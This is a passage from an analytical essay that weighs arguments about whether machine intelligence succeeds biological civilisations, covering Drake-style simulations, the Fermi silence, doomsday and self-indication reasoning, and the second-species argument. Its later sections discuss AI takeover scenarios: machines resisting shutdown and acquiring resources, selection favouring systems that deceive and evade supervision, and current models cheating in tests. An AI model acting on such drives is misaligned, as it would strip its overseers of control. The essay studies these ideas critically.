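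The result also depends on machine civilisations lasting a billion years. If they last a million years on average and s is 1%, the biological share rises from 0.01% to about 9%. The calculation also assumes that every biological civilisation lasts 1,000 years, then either has machine successors or disappears. If 1% of civilisations instead gave way to machines for a billion years, and 10% kept control of their machines and lasted just as long, biological civilisations would account for about 91% of the total years. Dick can leave this case out only because he assumes the Intelligence Principle, under which it does not happen.

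The short-window argument is therefore good evidence about the nature of any aliens we detect, provided that s is not minute and that few civilisations stay in charge of their machines for very long. It assumes the probability that "AI at all" requires and does not estimate it. (The physicist Raphael Bousso starts from the fact that we are not machines ourselves and reaches the opposite conclusion about how common they are.)

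### De Visscher's simulation

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), Alex De Visscher, an engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, replaced Dick's single ratio with a simulation. The simulation runs the Drake equation in two linked versions, one for biological civilisations and one for artificial ones. Both use the same ranges for the number of stars, the number of habitable planets, and the chances of life and of intelligence, and they differ only in the last two factors.

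One is the chance that an intelligent species produces something able to communicate between the stars. For biological civilisations De Visscher used a range from 1% to 100%. For AI he assumed an extra filter as hard to pass as the first, which stretches the range down to 0.01%. The other factor is the lifetime, and he varied it to make three scenarios:

- In the base case, biological civilisations have a median lifetime of 1,000 years and artificial ones a million. The extra filter and the longer life roughly cancel out, and the median galaxy has 0.46 biological civilisations and 0.68 artificial ones.
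- In the second scenario both kinds have a median lifetime of a million years. The median number of biological civilisations rises to 68, about 100 times the artificial number.
- In the third, biological civilisations go back to 1,000 years while artificial ones get a median of 100 million. The artificial median rises to 103 per galaxy.

A computer drew values for the factors 100,000 times or more in each scenario and recorded which kind of intelligence dominated.

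| Scenario | Region | Biological | Artificial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Milky Way | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Base case | Observable universe | 0.35% | 99.52% | 0.13% |
| Equal lifetimes | Milky Way | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Equal lifetimes | Observable universe | 0.43% | 99.52% | 0.05% |
| Very long-lived AI | Milky Way | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |
| Very long-lived AI | Observable universe | 0.008% | 99.97% | 0.022% |

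De Visscher calls the result very robust because AI wins in every row. However, the equal-lifetimes scenario gives reason for suspicion, since AI still wins the galaxy by 48.0% to 29.1% even though biological civilisations are about 100 times as numerous at the median.

This result comes from how he decides which kind dominates. A region counts as artificial if it contains at least one artificial civilisation, however many biological ones it also contains. In the equal-lifetimes scenario, the median number of biological civilisations per simulated galaxy is 68, so more than half of the galaxies contain at least one. If galaxies with both kinds counted as biological, biology would dominate more than 50% of the time, and AI could dominate at most 27% of the time.

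At the scale of the universe, the result depends almost entirely on the rule for deciding which form of intelligence is dominant. De Visscher treats the observable universe as about ten billion galaxies, and under his rule a single AI civilisation anywhere makes the whole universe count as artificial. But biological civilisations are just as sure to exist somewhere. Even at the first percentile of the base case, among the worst conditions for life that he simulated, the universe holds around 30 of them. The opposite rule would therefore give biology a probability of more than 99% in all three scenarios, for the same simulated universes.

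De Visscher bases his rule on how he expects an AI to protect itself against disasters such as exploding stars. It would send machines far and fast, perhaps tens of thousands of light years in one jump, and then fill in the space between. Biological species would spread much more slowly, so AI would be everywhere in a region that contained both. This argument is reasonable for a galaxy if the machines last long enough. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, they would need about a million years to cross the Milky Way, and in the first two scenarios half of the artificial civilisations do not last that long. The argument fails for the observable universe, because nothing limited by the speed of light could fill it even in ten billion years, the longest lifetime he allows.

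He tested the result by changing the inputs. When he made the origin of life extremely improbable, 95% of simulated galaxies were empty, and AI still beat biology in the rest, by 3.5% to 1.5% of all galaxies. But he never changed the rule for ties, which is the assumption that matters most, so the tests do not show whether the result depends on it.

"Dominant" also has a weaker meaning here than in the question of who succeeds humanity. De Visscher thinks an AI that met an unrelated biological species would ignore or study it, since the species would be neither a threat nor a resource. The species could then keep running its own planet for a million years in a galaxy he counts as dominated by AI. The simulation also cannot show how often civilisations give way to their machines. Its extra filter is the chance of building a capable AI, not of losing control to one, and De Visscher chose the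 filter's range by assuming that this step is as hard as the one before it.

### Why the sky is quiet if machines take over

If long-lived machines often replace their makers, some have had billions of years to spread, and it is odd that we have noticed none. Shostak thinks the first machines to appear might dominate the intelligence of the whole galaxy in a "winner take all" contest. If any machines had already won, we might expect to live in their territory, so his view makes the lack of evidence harder to explain.

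Garrett has suggested that we see no sign of other civilisations because AI destroys them before they settle other planets. AI would then be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all matter in the universe from producing a civilisation that spreads among the stars. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that biological civilisations may be detectable for only 100 or 200 years, but the machines that replaced them ought to be visible too. For AI to explain the silence, it would have to destroy its makers and then stop working, stay at home or keep very quiet. If it stopped working, the civilisation would have no successor, which would count against AI becoming dominant.

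Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, uses the lack of any sign of alien civilisations to argue against machine successors. He expects wealthy, intelligent species to have too few children to replace themselves. If the world's fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, his model leaves fewer than 10,000 people soon after the year 3000. Machines would do more and more of the work as the population shrank, so he asks why alien machines have not outlasted their makers and colonised the galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop when their owners die out.

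Spreading between stars does not obviously require consciousness, however. A self-copying probe has to navigate, mine, build and repair. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) holds that such probes need AI to function, but that means they need certain abilities, not necessarily consciousness. Dougan's inference also requires many earlier civilisations to have existed, the assumption for which there is the least evidence.

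*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) gives the expected number of civilisations visible across the universe as N × p × q. N is the number of planets that could support life, perhaps 10^22, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that the civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe. Since we see no such civilisation, N × p × q cannot be much larger than 1. So p × q must be extremely small, but we cannot tell from the absence of visible civilisations alone which of the two is small.

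The result of Verendel and Häggström's Bayesian calculation depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If p and q are independent and every value is equally likely beforehand, silence lowers the expected value of q, and finding primitive life elsewhere lowers it much further. If p and q instead rise and fall together, because the universe is either friendly or hostile to complexity at every stage, finding primitive life raises the expected value of q. They call all conclusions of this kind "highly tentative", because there is too little data to override the assumptions.

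The same reasoning applies to machine successors. Suppose that 100 civilisations in our galaxy reached humanity's level long enough ago for their descendants to have got here, and that one machine successor in ten spreads in a way we would notice. If 90% of civilisations give way to machines, the chance that we would have noticed none of their successors is 0.91^100, or about 1 in 12,000. If only 1% do, the chance is 0.999^100, or about 90%. On these assumptions, the fact that we have noticed none would be very strong evidence against the idea that nearly all civilisations give way to machines.

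But suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody came before us, in which case the sky is certain to be silent. The overall chance of silence is then 50% if takeovers are nearly universal and about 95% if they are rare, so silence only about halves the odds that takeovers are nearly universal rather than rare. If the chance that nobody came before us is 10%, silence cuts those odds about ninefold. In general, silence cannot push the odds below their previous value multiplied by the chance that nobody came before us. Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial chance that we are alone, which is why they call pessimism about humanity's survival based on the silence unfounded. Their figures count civilisations that are detectable now. The chance that none ever arose must be lower, so silence could be somewhat stronger evidence against near-universal takeovers than their percentages suggest.

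Some of the scientists who expect machine successors also expect them to be quiet. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that natural selection favoured aggression in biological species but will not shape machines, which may lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. De Visscher thinks that an efficient AI would see detectable signals as a waste of resources. Both explanations have to hold for almost every machine civilisation that ever existed, because a single exception could fill the galaxy in a few million years. De Visscher tries to rule out rogue AIs by supposing that AIs merge when they meet. Rees and Livio offer nothing similar, and selection might return among machines that copy themselves, since the ones that spread would become the most numerous.

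Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, makes this objection in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He argues that once a civilisation's machines can run, repair and extend its industry in space with little help from living beings, expansion takes too few resources and is too useful for everyone to refuse. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a large nuclear power station generates in half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star system within 100 light years. If some probes built a few more from local materials, they could fill the part of the galaxy within reach in about ten million years.

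A civilisation would send probes as insurance. In Ivliev's formula, a backup around another star is worth having if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything at home, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and c is the cost of the backup. Because c is so small, any civilisation that cares about its survival and sees some risk to it should send a few probes. Telescopes could easily miss such small, mostly dormant probes, but the absence of old ones in our neighbourhood would be evidence that nobody sent them. Ivliev concludes that no long-lived civilisation past the threshold ever arose close enough to reach us.

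This partly restores the silence as evidence, but the evidence is now the absence of probes in the solar system rather than the absence of galaxy-sized engineering. The absence of probes is much less well established, because hardly anyone has searched for alien objects in the solar system, and Ivliev admits that a small, inactive one would be very hard to find. His conclusion also has several possible explanations. Life may be rare, civilisations may collapse early, or AI may ruin them before they leave home.

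Ivliev's argument also does not depend on whether machines or their makers are in control. In his scenario, the probes need capable AI, but the civilisation that launches them can still shut each one down. A species that controlled its machines would have the same reasons to send probes, and about the same means, as machines that had replaced their makers. If both would spread equally readily, the silent sky is equally likely whether or not machines usually take over. It would then be evidence that few civilisations in our part of the galaxy became able to send probes, but it would not change the probability of machine succession. The example with 100 civilisations gave a stronger result only because it assumed that biological civilisations do not spread.

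## The argument that we should expect to be typical observers

In *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, Raphael Bousso (2015) argues against machine succession without relying on astronomical evidence. If thinking machines replaced humanity and then vastly outnumbered or outlasted it, everyone alive today would be among the first tiny fraction of all the intelligent beings that ever live on Earth. Bousso considers this too unlikely to believe. He infers from our being human that most minds are probably not artificial, contrary to Dick, who concluded that most are because machines last so long.

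He makes the typicality assumption, which means he reasons as if we were drawn at random from some set of observers. The set must not be chosen to make us look special. A randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of all humans, and a randomly chosen intelligent thing, human or artificial, has the same chance of being among the first 0.1% of its kind. We know how many people came before us but not how many observers will come after, so we don't know our place in the whole sequence.

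Bousso thinks that if we are typical observers, it is extremely unlikely that humans will survive for many millions of years, or that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of machines will replace them. He expects humanity to end within the next million years, but he adds that we can't infer from typicality whether AI will be the cause. A takeover by machines that were few, or that soon died out themselves, would not make us unusual.

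Bousso defends the assumption by arguing that scientists rely on it all the time. An electron in a hydrogen atom has a tiny chance of being a mile from its proton, but nobody who finds an electron supposes that it belongs to an atom a mile away. When physicists reject a theory because it makes their results extremely improbable, they assume that they are not highly atypical observers.

### From the Berlin Wall to doomsday

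Bousso credits this kind of reasoning to the astrophysicists J. Richard Gott and Alexander Vilenkin, among others. Vilenkin's "principle of mediocrity" treats our civilisation as a random pick from all civilisations, and Gott applied a similar idea to time. In 1969 Gott saw the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. If he had come at a random moment in its life, there was a 95% chance that his visit fell in the middle 95% of it. In that case, the Wall would last for between 1/39 and 39 times its current age, or between about two and a half months and 312 more years. It came down 20 years later. The same calculation gives a 95% chance that humanity, which is roughly 200,000 years old, will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

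The physicist Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), identifies two flaws in Gott's method of forecasting how long a thing will last from its age. First, Gott initially ignored everything else we might know about how long it will last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), gives the extreme example of a conspirator who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and would be foolish to forecast its future from its age. Second, Gott overlooked that long-lived things are more likely to be around when somebody looks. Olum checked the rule against Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. It gave one young show a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the chance based on the record was only 78%.

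Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie avoided the first flaw by starting from ordinary estimates of humanity's prospects and then adjusting them. Their version, the doomsday argument, works like a draw from an urn. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball and finds the number 7. That number is 100,000 times as likely to come from the small urn, so the urn almost certainly holds ten balls. In the argument, people in order of birth take the place of the balls. Since the chance of having any particular place in a line of N observers is 1/N, the rule is

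new odds of few observers = old odds × (total observers if there are many ÷ total observers if there are few)

Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. The larger total is 1,000 times the smaller, so a person who began by giving the smaller total a 5% chance should now give it about 98%.

The ratio is far larger for machine succession. Estimates of the number of people born so far range from about 60 billion to the 100 billion in *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument*. If the number is 100 billion, there might be almost no more observers after us, or there might be a million times as many machine observers, which is 10^17. Someone who began by thinking these two futures equally likely should now think the machine future a million times less likely than the other. Someone who began 99% sure of the machine future should now give it about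 1 chance in 10,000.

One objection is that nobody alive now could have been one of the machines, because the machines do not exist yet. Leslie answered with a thought experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others receive them several centuries later. If you hold an emerald and do not know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, because 5,000 of the 5,003 holders would win that bet. But unlike the emerald holders, we know when we live. Bostrom therefore looked for a thought experiment in which people know everything relevant except their place in the human sequence, and which shows what they should conclude when they learn it. He did not find one that worked, and he concluded that nobody had yet given a sceptic a compelling reason to accept the probabilities on which the doomsday argument depends.

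### Weighing minds instead of counting them

Animals vastly outnumber people, and many are probably conscious, so a conscious individual picked at random on Earth would almost certainly not be human. This is a problem for anyone who expects to be a typical observer. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, tries to solve it by changing what is picked at random.

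Pereira starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from a set of observers called their reference class. Bostrom also proposed a version that samples moments of experience instead of whole lives, and wondered in a footnote whether clearer or more intense moments should have more weight. Pereira makes that weighting a principle by sampling a random point in "consciousness-space-time", where a mind takes up more room the more it experiences. He compares this with the Earth's surface, where a random point is more likely to be water than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

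Pereira's argument concerns what the philosopher David Chalmers calls AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is beyond a mouse. If people created one, Pereira reasons, many would follow, or the first would grow enormously. Either way, AI++ would account for most of the conscious experience there ever is, and human experience would be highly untypical. Since we should expect our experience to be typical, he concludes that people will probably never create AI++.

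A limit below AI++ lowers the chance of human-level AI, but Pereira allows that the chance could still be above 50%. Similarly, learning that a road is shorter than 100 miles makes it somewhat less likely that the road is at least 10 miles long. Machines that matched or modestly surpassed people could become dominant without making human experience rare.

Pereira considers two objections. The first is that superintelligent machines might spend their computing power on simulating people like us, which would keep human minds common. He doubts this because a simulated world can never do more computation than the computer that runs it. The second is that the machines might not be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued with his Chinese Room. A person in a room who follows English instructions for handling Chinese symbols can produce perfect answers without understanding Chinese, and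 Searle held that digital computers are in the same position. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, and that Searle accepted that a machine built like a brain could be conscious. These replies show only that superintelligent machines could be conscious, but Pereira's argument requires that most of them would be.

A more basic weakness is that Pereira adopts his weighting because humans would not be typical without it, and then uses human typicality to make a forecast. He admits that nobody knows whether humans account for a large share of Earth's conscious experience. If experience were weighted by number of brain cells, ants might already have a larger share than humans.

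The forecast is also an extremely strong claim. A few civilisations that gave way to vast populations of conscious machines would account for most experience, just as a few long-lived machine civilisations can account for most civilisation-years. The typicality argument therefore requires the fraction of civilisations that give way to such machines to be minute, which is far more than our failure to detect other civilisations could establish.

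### Whether machines belong in the reference class

The argument so far assumes that machines are in the same reference class as people. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, raised the problem of which observers to include with machine successors in mind, citing Moravec's "mind children". The class cannot include everything, because nobody could have turned out to be an oak tree. It also cannot be arbitrarily narrow, because someone who counted only people born on or after their own birthday would always be among the first and so have to expect the world to end soon.

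Leslie thought that little depended on the choice of reference class. He argued that the next few centuries would probably be crowded with people, and that machines anyone would call human were unlikely to appear in that time. Bostrom answered that many experts expected machines with human-level thought within the first half of this century, and progress since then has made Leslie's assumption much harder to defend. Leslie also suggested choosing the class to suit the question, so that a person interested only in two-armed humans could count only those. But this gives conflicting answers to the same question. For example, if people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same moment as everyone else, counting only them gives one probability that humanity ends by 2100, and counting all humans gives another.

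If machines do not belong in the reference class, the argument reverses. Bostrom notes that it would then imply only that the transition to "posthumans" is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived. An early machine takeover would be a good explanation for our position in human history.

Four possible futures show how much this matters. The starting percentages are invented, and about 100 billion humans ever live in each future except the second.

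| Future | Starting guess | If machines count | If machines do not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends soon with no successor | 20% | 67% | 29% |
| Humans keep control and 10^17 people live | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.00004% |
| Machines take over and 10^17 machine observers exist | 40% | 0.0001% | 57% |
| Machines take over but there are very few of them | 10% | 33% | 14% |
| Machines take over, in total | 50% | 33% | 71% |

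If machines count as observers, the large machine future and the large human future both become extremely unlikely, and the odds between them stay at four to three. The chance of any machine takeover falls only from 50% to 33%, because a takeover by a handful of machines adds almost nothing to the number of observers. Pereira's weighting would also rule out a handful of vast, long-lived minds, so the fourth future would have to contain little machine experience. If machines do not count, the same evidence raises the chance of a takeover to 71%.

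It is odd that a forecast about power should depend on which beings count as observers. *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom*, a set of online notes, imagines us discovering that trillions of self-copying probes have been spreading through the galaxy for millions of years. The discovery should change what we expect for our own species, but it seems strange that the change should also depend on whether the probes are conscious. Olum makes a similar complaint about an example with rooms that may contain chimpanzees. People who already know they are human would have to settle whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class before working out how a coin fell.

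### Whether existing is evidence

Early humans who used the doomsday argument would have been wrong. When perhaps a few million people had been born, they would have predicted that billions more were very unlikely to follow. Bousso accepts this, but replies that if every human who ever lives bets that they are not among the first 0.1%, 99.9% of them win. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom gives the same reply to the objection that Cro-Magnons would have been wrong, although he rejects the doomsday argument for other reasons.

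The reply is correct about the whole class, but less comforting to people who live before any machine takeover. If a large takeover comes, every human who made the bet loses, and nearly all the winners are machines. Imagine 100 planets, each of which has produced 100 billion people. On 50 of them, 10^17 machines will follow, and on the other 50 nobody will. If the people on every planet predict that no machines are coming, half of them are right. Bostrom's own calculation gives the same result. When we know what proportion of civilisations become large, our early position only cancels the effect of most observers living in large civilisations, so the probability that ours becomes large is that proportion. If we suspect that other civilisations exist but don't know the proportion, he says, the doomsday argument still shifts our estimate towards more civilisations staying small.

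Olum thinks that the cancellation always happens. In his example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On Leslie's reasoning, you should be 99% confident of heads, since a person among a thousand would probably be in a higher room. Olum replies that you were a hundred times as likely to exist if the coin landed tails, so the odds are even. He compares this to an experimenter drawing subjects at random from a large pool. Someone who is chosen should take that as evidence that the experimenter needed many subjects.

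The principle behind this is the self-indication assumption, under which our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by N, the number of observers, and typicality multiplies it by 1/N, so the two cancel exactly. In the machine example, a millionfold increase offsets a millionfold decrease, and every percentage in the table returns to its starting value whether or not machines count. According to Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Dennis Dieks first made this argument in 1992, and Kopf and colleagues showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact.

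They reject self-indication because of what it implies in other cases. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under self-indication, a "presumptuous philosopher" could tell them that they don't need to run the deciding experiment, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally probable, but suggests that they may not. Most people would refuse to give a stranger a dollar today for ten tomorrow, and would still refuse if he promised ten million, so they must find his promise less credible the bigger it is. Theories may likewise start out less probable the larger the universe they describe.

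Bostrom and Ćirković respond with an example in which two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. A philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 and loses. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, yet he is still confident enough to take the same bet again. The example is effective, although Olum could reply that such a result would almost never occur if self-indication were correct. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, defends self-indication on other grounds. He argues that the doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their place in the order of births, so it could offset self-indication for them too, but Bostrom and Ćirković disagree.

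Two later arguments are meant to avoid the cancellation. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, averages over the ways that observers might be spread through space, and finds that a preference for more total observers then has no effect on the number to expect here. He forecasts a 0.2% chance of global catastrophe each year, or about 18% over a century, but this covers catastrophes of every kind and does not single out machine succession. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, argues from our importance instead of our place in the birth order. People who live at a turning point for all of later history would be extraordinarily influential, which is untypical, so perhaps there will be no long later history. He notes that we can avoid that conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future. The argument would therefore count against a long future that people alive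 today decide, but not against one that they can do little to shape.

### What each side must accept

If we accept typicality and reject self-indication, our plans seem to affect events that they have no ordinary way of influencing. In Olum's example, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and doing great damage. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space, and so multiply its numbers, if and only if the star explodes. By the doomsday reasoning, the explosion is now unlikely, because it would place us extremely early among all humans. By the same reasoning, a binding promise to build 10^17 conscious machines after any AI takeover would help to prevent the takeover. Those who accept self-indication must instead agree with the presumptuous philosopher. They must also be certain that the universe holds infinitely many observers if they initially gave that possibility any chance.

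Bostrom (2002) accepts neither result. *Anthropic Bias* lets a person's reference class change from moment to moment, so we need not put ourselves in the same class as minds in the distant future. The doomsday argument is then inconclusive, because a reasonable person may reject the choice of class it depends on. This makes the choice partly subjective. He argues that scientific uses of the same reasoning are still sound, because they give nearly the same answer for a wide range of classes. The forecast about machines lacks this stability, since changing the class is enough to reverse it.

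Typicality could even undermine the claim that AI would come before aliens. Any aliens would exist whether or not they reached Earth, so their arrival would add no observers and incur no penalty. A millionfold penalty would cut a sceptic's 1% chance of AI takeover per century to 1 in 100 million, half the naive alien rate. But the penalty applies only to takeovers that produce enormous numbers of conscious machines. If one takeover in a thousand produced few machines or unconscious ones, the rate for AI would still be about 1 in 100,000 per century, hundreds of times the naive alien rate.

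A rough way to estimate the probability of "AI at all" despite the disagreement is to average the results of the competing rules. In the example with four futures, typicality gives a 33% chance of machine takeover if machines count as observers and 71% if they do not, while self-indication leaves it at 50%. With equal weights the average is 52%, close to the starting 50%. If the chance of a takeover by very few machines starts at 1% instead of 10%, and the other 9 points are added to the large takeover, the average falls to 42%. A reader who is confident that machines would be conscious and numerous should lower the estimate further. But for anyone who gives self-indication a one-in-three chance of being right, the estimate stays at or above a third of their original probability, however many machines they imagine.

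## Whether greater intelligence brings dominance

The arguments from old civilisations and from typical observers do not address a claim that MacGowan and Ordway asserted without argument, that people cannot keep control of a machine cleverer than themselves. The best-known argument for this claim is the "second species" argument, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo named in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any cognitive task a person can.) Ngo begins with the fact that intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. If machines become better than people at those tasks and are not motivated to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

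Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had called the same worry the "gorilla problem" a year earlier. Gorillas share an ancestor with us, and their survival now depends mostly on human decisions. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes his definition, which asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines with much greater intelligence. Russell was still worried in February 2026, when he warned that technology executives were playing Russian roulette in a race that could end in human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

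Ngo's argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
2. That AI will act on its own initiative towards large-scale goals.
3. Its goals will conflict with what people want.
4. It will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only a significant chance that all four premises come true if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply, and someone who gave each of them 80% would end up at 41%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later built a numerical estimate from a similar chain of premises. Ngo gives no numbers, but he ranks the premises by confidence. He is most confident that people will build machines much more intelligent than humans, then that the machines would gain control, then that their goals would conflict with ours, and he is least confident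 that they would have large-scale goals.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras in India, disputes even the premise that Ngo trusts most. He thinks people could simply decline to build superintelligence. In *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, an interview with Warrier (2026), he asks why nobody is cloning humans, and answers that some things cost more than they are worth. He says investors could likewise agree to fund only AI that directly benefits people, and he can't see the economic value of superintelligence. Cloning does show that restraint is possible, but it never offered companies large profits or armies an advantage, as AI does. Each small improvement in AI also earns money well before superintelligence, so there may never be one clear moment at which to decline. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.,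 2025) found that the number of projects openly aiming at superintelligence had risen markedly, with Meta and Alibaba among those pursuing it.

Sinha (2026) objects to the picture as a whole, arguing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of superintelligent entities escaping human oversight is a broken metaphor and misdirects public concern. The word "species" is misleading, since AI systems do not breed and companies decide which ones exist. But the word does not appear in the four premises, and their truth does not depend on it.

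### What the human rise shows

Most of the support for the fourth premise is historical. As AI Impacts summarizes it, humans tend to prevail over other animals in conflicts over land because of their superior cognitive abilities. AI Impacts lists three objections to this argument.

Intelligence does not generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they don't seem to dominate moths in any sense. Perhaps intelligence matters only above some threshold, where a species can start to accumulate technology. In that case, only one species has ever crossed the threshold, which is weak evidence about how reliably crossing it leads to control.

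Another objection is that the term "cognitive abilities" is too vague, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is more specific and lists planning, persuasion and coordination. An AI that was better than people at all three could take control of important resources and institutions. Human preferences would then stop counting, even if the AI bore people no ill will, because people could no longer enforce them.

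The most serious objection is that humans owe their dominance more to culture than to individual brains. Dick noted that brain capacity has stayed the same for 100,000 years, but for most of that time people had no farms, cities or engines. Their power increased greatly only in the last few thousand years, as knowledge accumulated and populations grew. The Industrial Revolution did not follow any increase in innate intelligence. Individual intelligence was not enough to bring dominance for most of human history, though it was probably necessary, since chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated no comparable knowledge.

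This objection is weaker against AI than it looks. AI systems do not need to spend 100,000 years building a culture, because they learn from the written record of ours. Much of what a person knows dies with them, whereas an AI model can pass on what it has learned instantly, as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) note in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* A company can also run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. So AI would have shared knowledge and large numbers as well as individual ability. But learning from text would not give it the rest of what culture has built up. People own the land and power stations, and they staff the courts and armies.

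Another weakness of the comparison with apes is that chimpanzees did not design humans, test them before release or keep an off switch. Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, replies that humans have off switches too, such as the throat, but chimpanzees have never managed to use them because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He argues that a superintelligent machine would do this better. His reply assumes that the machine already wants to stay on and has had time to prepare, and chimpanzees never had the chance to inspect a human before it could want to survive or prepare for threats. Carlsmith sums up the ape argument as advice to chimpanzees to be careful about inventing humans, and calls it "very far from airtight logic".

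### Whether AI would have goals of its own

Ngo expects AI systems to develop goals because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and because a goal learned in a small setting will sometimes grow in scope when the system moves to a larger one. He concedes that this reasoning may be too anthropomorphic. He adds that humans succeeded through "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence, and that a machine might have the intelligence without the drive.

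Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues against AI takeover mainly on the grounds that intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that this wish comes instead from our evolution as social animals that competed for rank. LeCun notes that orangutans, which are clever but solitary, show little interest in dominating others, and that the cleverest people are seldom in charge. He also thinks engineers can build machines that act only to meet objectives set by people, within limits the machines cannot override. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's table of expert predictions lists him as the most sceptical about timing, with AGI arriving between 2040 and 2050 or later. Rapid progress has made that date look late, but his argument about motives does not depend on the date.

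The usual reply, which Bostrom has developed at length, is that an AI could come to dominate without wanting to. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and a machine cannot achieve its goal after being switched off, so it has a reason to acquire these resources and prevent a shutdown. This argument applies to machines that pursue large goals without limit, which LeCun says nobody should build. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether every developer will build in limits and whether those limits will hold. Current AI systems sometimes cheat or deceive in tests, so limits do fail, but cheating on a task is very different from pursuing a plan for years.

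LeCun's remark about clever people is also weaker evidence than it seems. The cleverest person is only slightly more capable than a typical one and can be in only one place. The gap in capability between humans and chimpanzees is larger, and humans did end up in charge.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems could acquire a drive for power that nobody gave them. In his account, natural selection acts on any population, biological or not, whose members vary, whose offspring resemble them, and some of whose members leave more offspring than others. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers choose some systems far more than others. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that work with little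 supervision, deceive when it is useful and gain influence, because an organisation that refused to use them would lose to one that did.

This kind of selection can be fast. Suppose 1 system in 100 has a trait that makes people copy it 20% more than its rivals at each update. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, and after about 25 updates half of all systems have it. With four updates a year, that takes a little over six years.

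Whether the trait would be dangerous depends on who does the selecting. Human use of machines is closer to breeding, which turned wolves into dogs, than to natural selection, as Samuel Butler had it. If customers prefer obedient systems, selection will make AI more obedient. Hendrycks's argument is more convincing where buyers can see results but not methods, since a system that cuts corners will then look better than one that doesn't. It would also be stronger if AI systems began to choose, buy and train other AI systems, because human preferences would no longer guide the selection.

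In Ngo's argument, a machine with large goals is a threat only if those goals conflict with what people want. This is his third premise, and he thinks conflict is the default because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people really want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong, whereas a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent them. Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that people could perhaps "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with systems designed for safety from the start. But he thinks an earlier and less visible threshold matters more, the point at which machines capable of escaping control are nearer than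 a solution to the control problem. Most of the people he talks to think we have already passed it.

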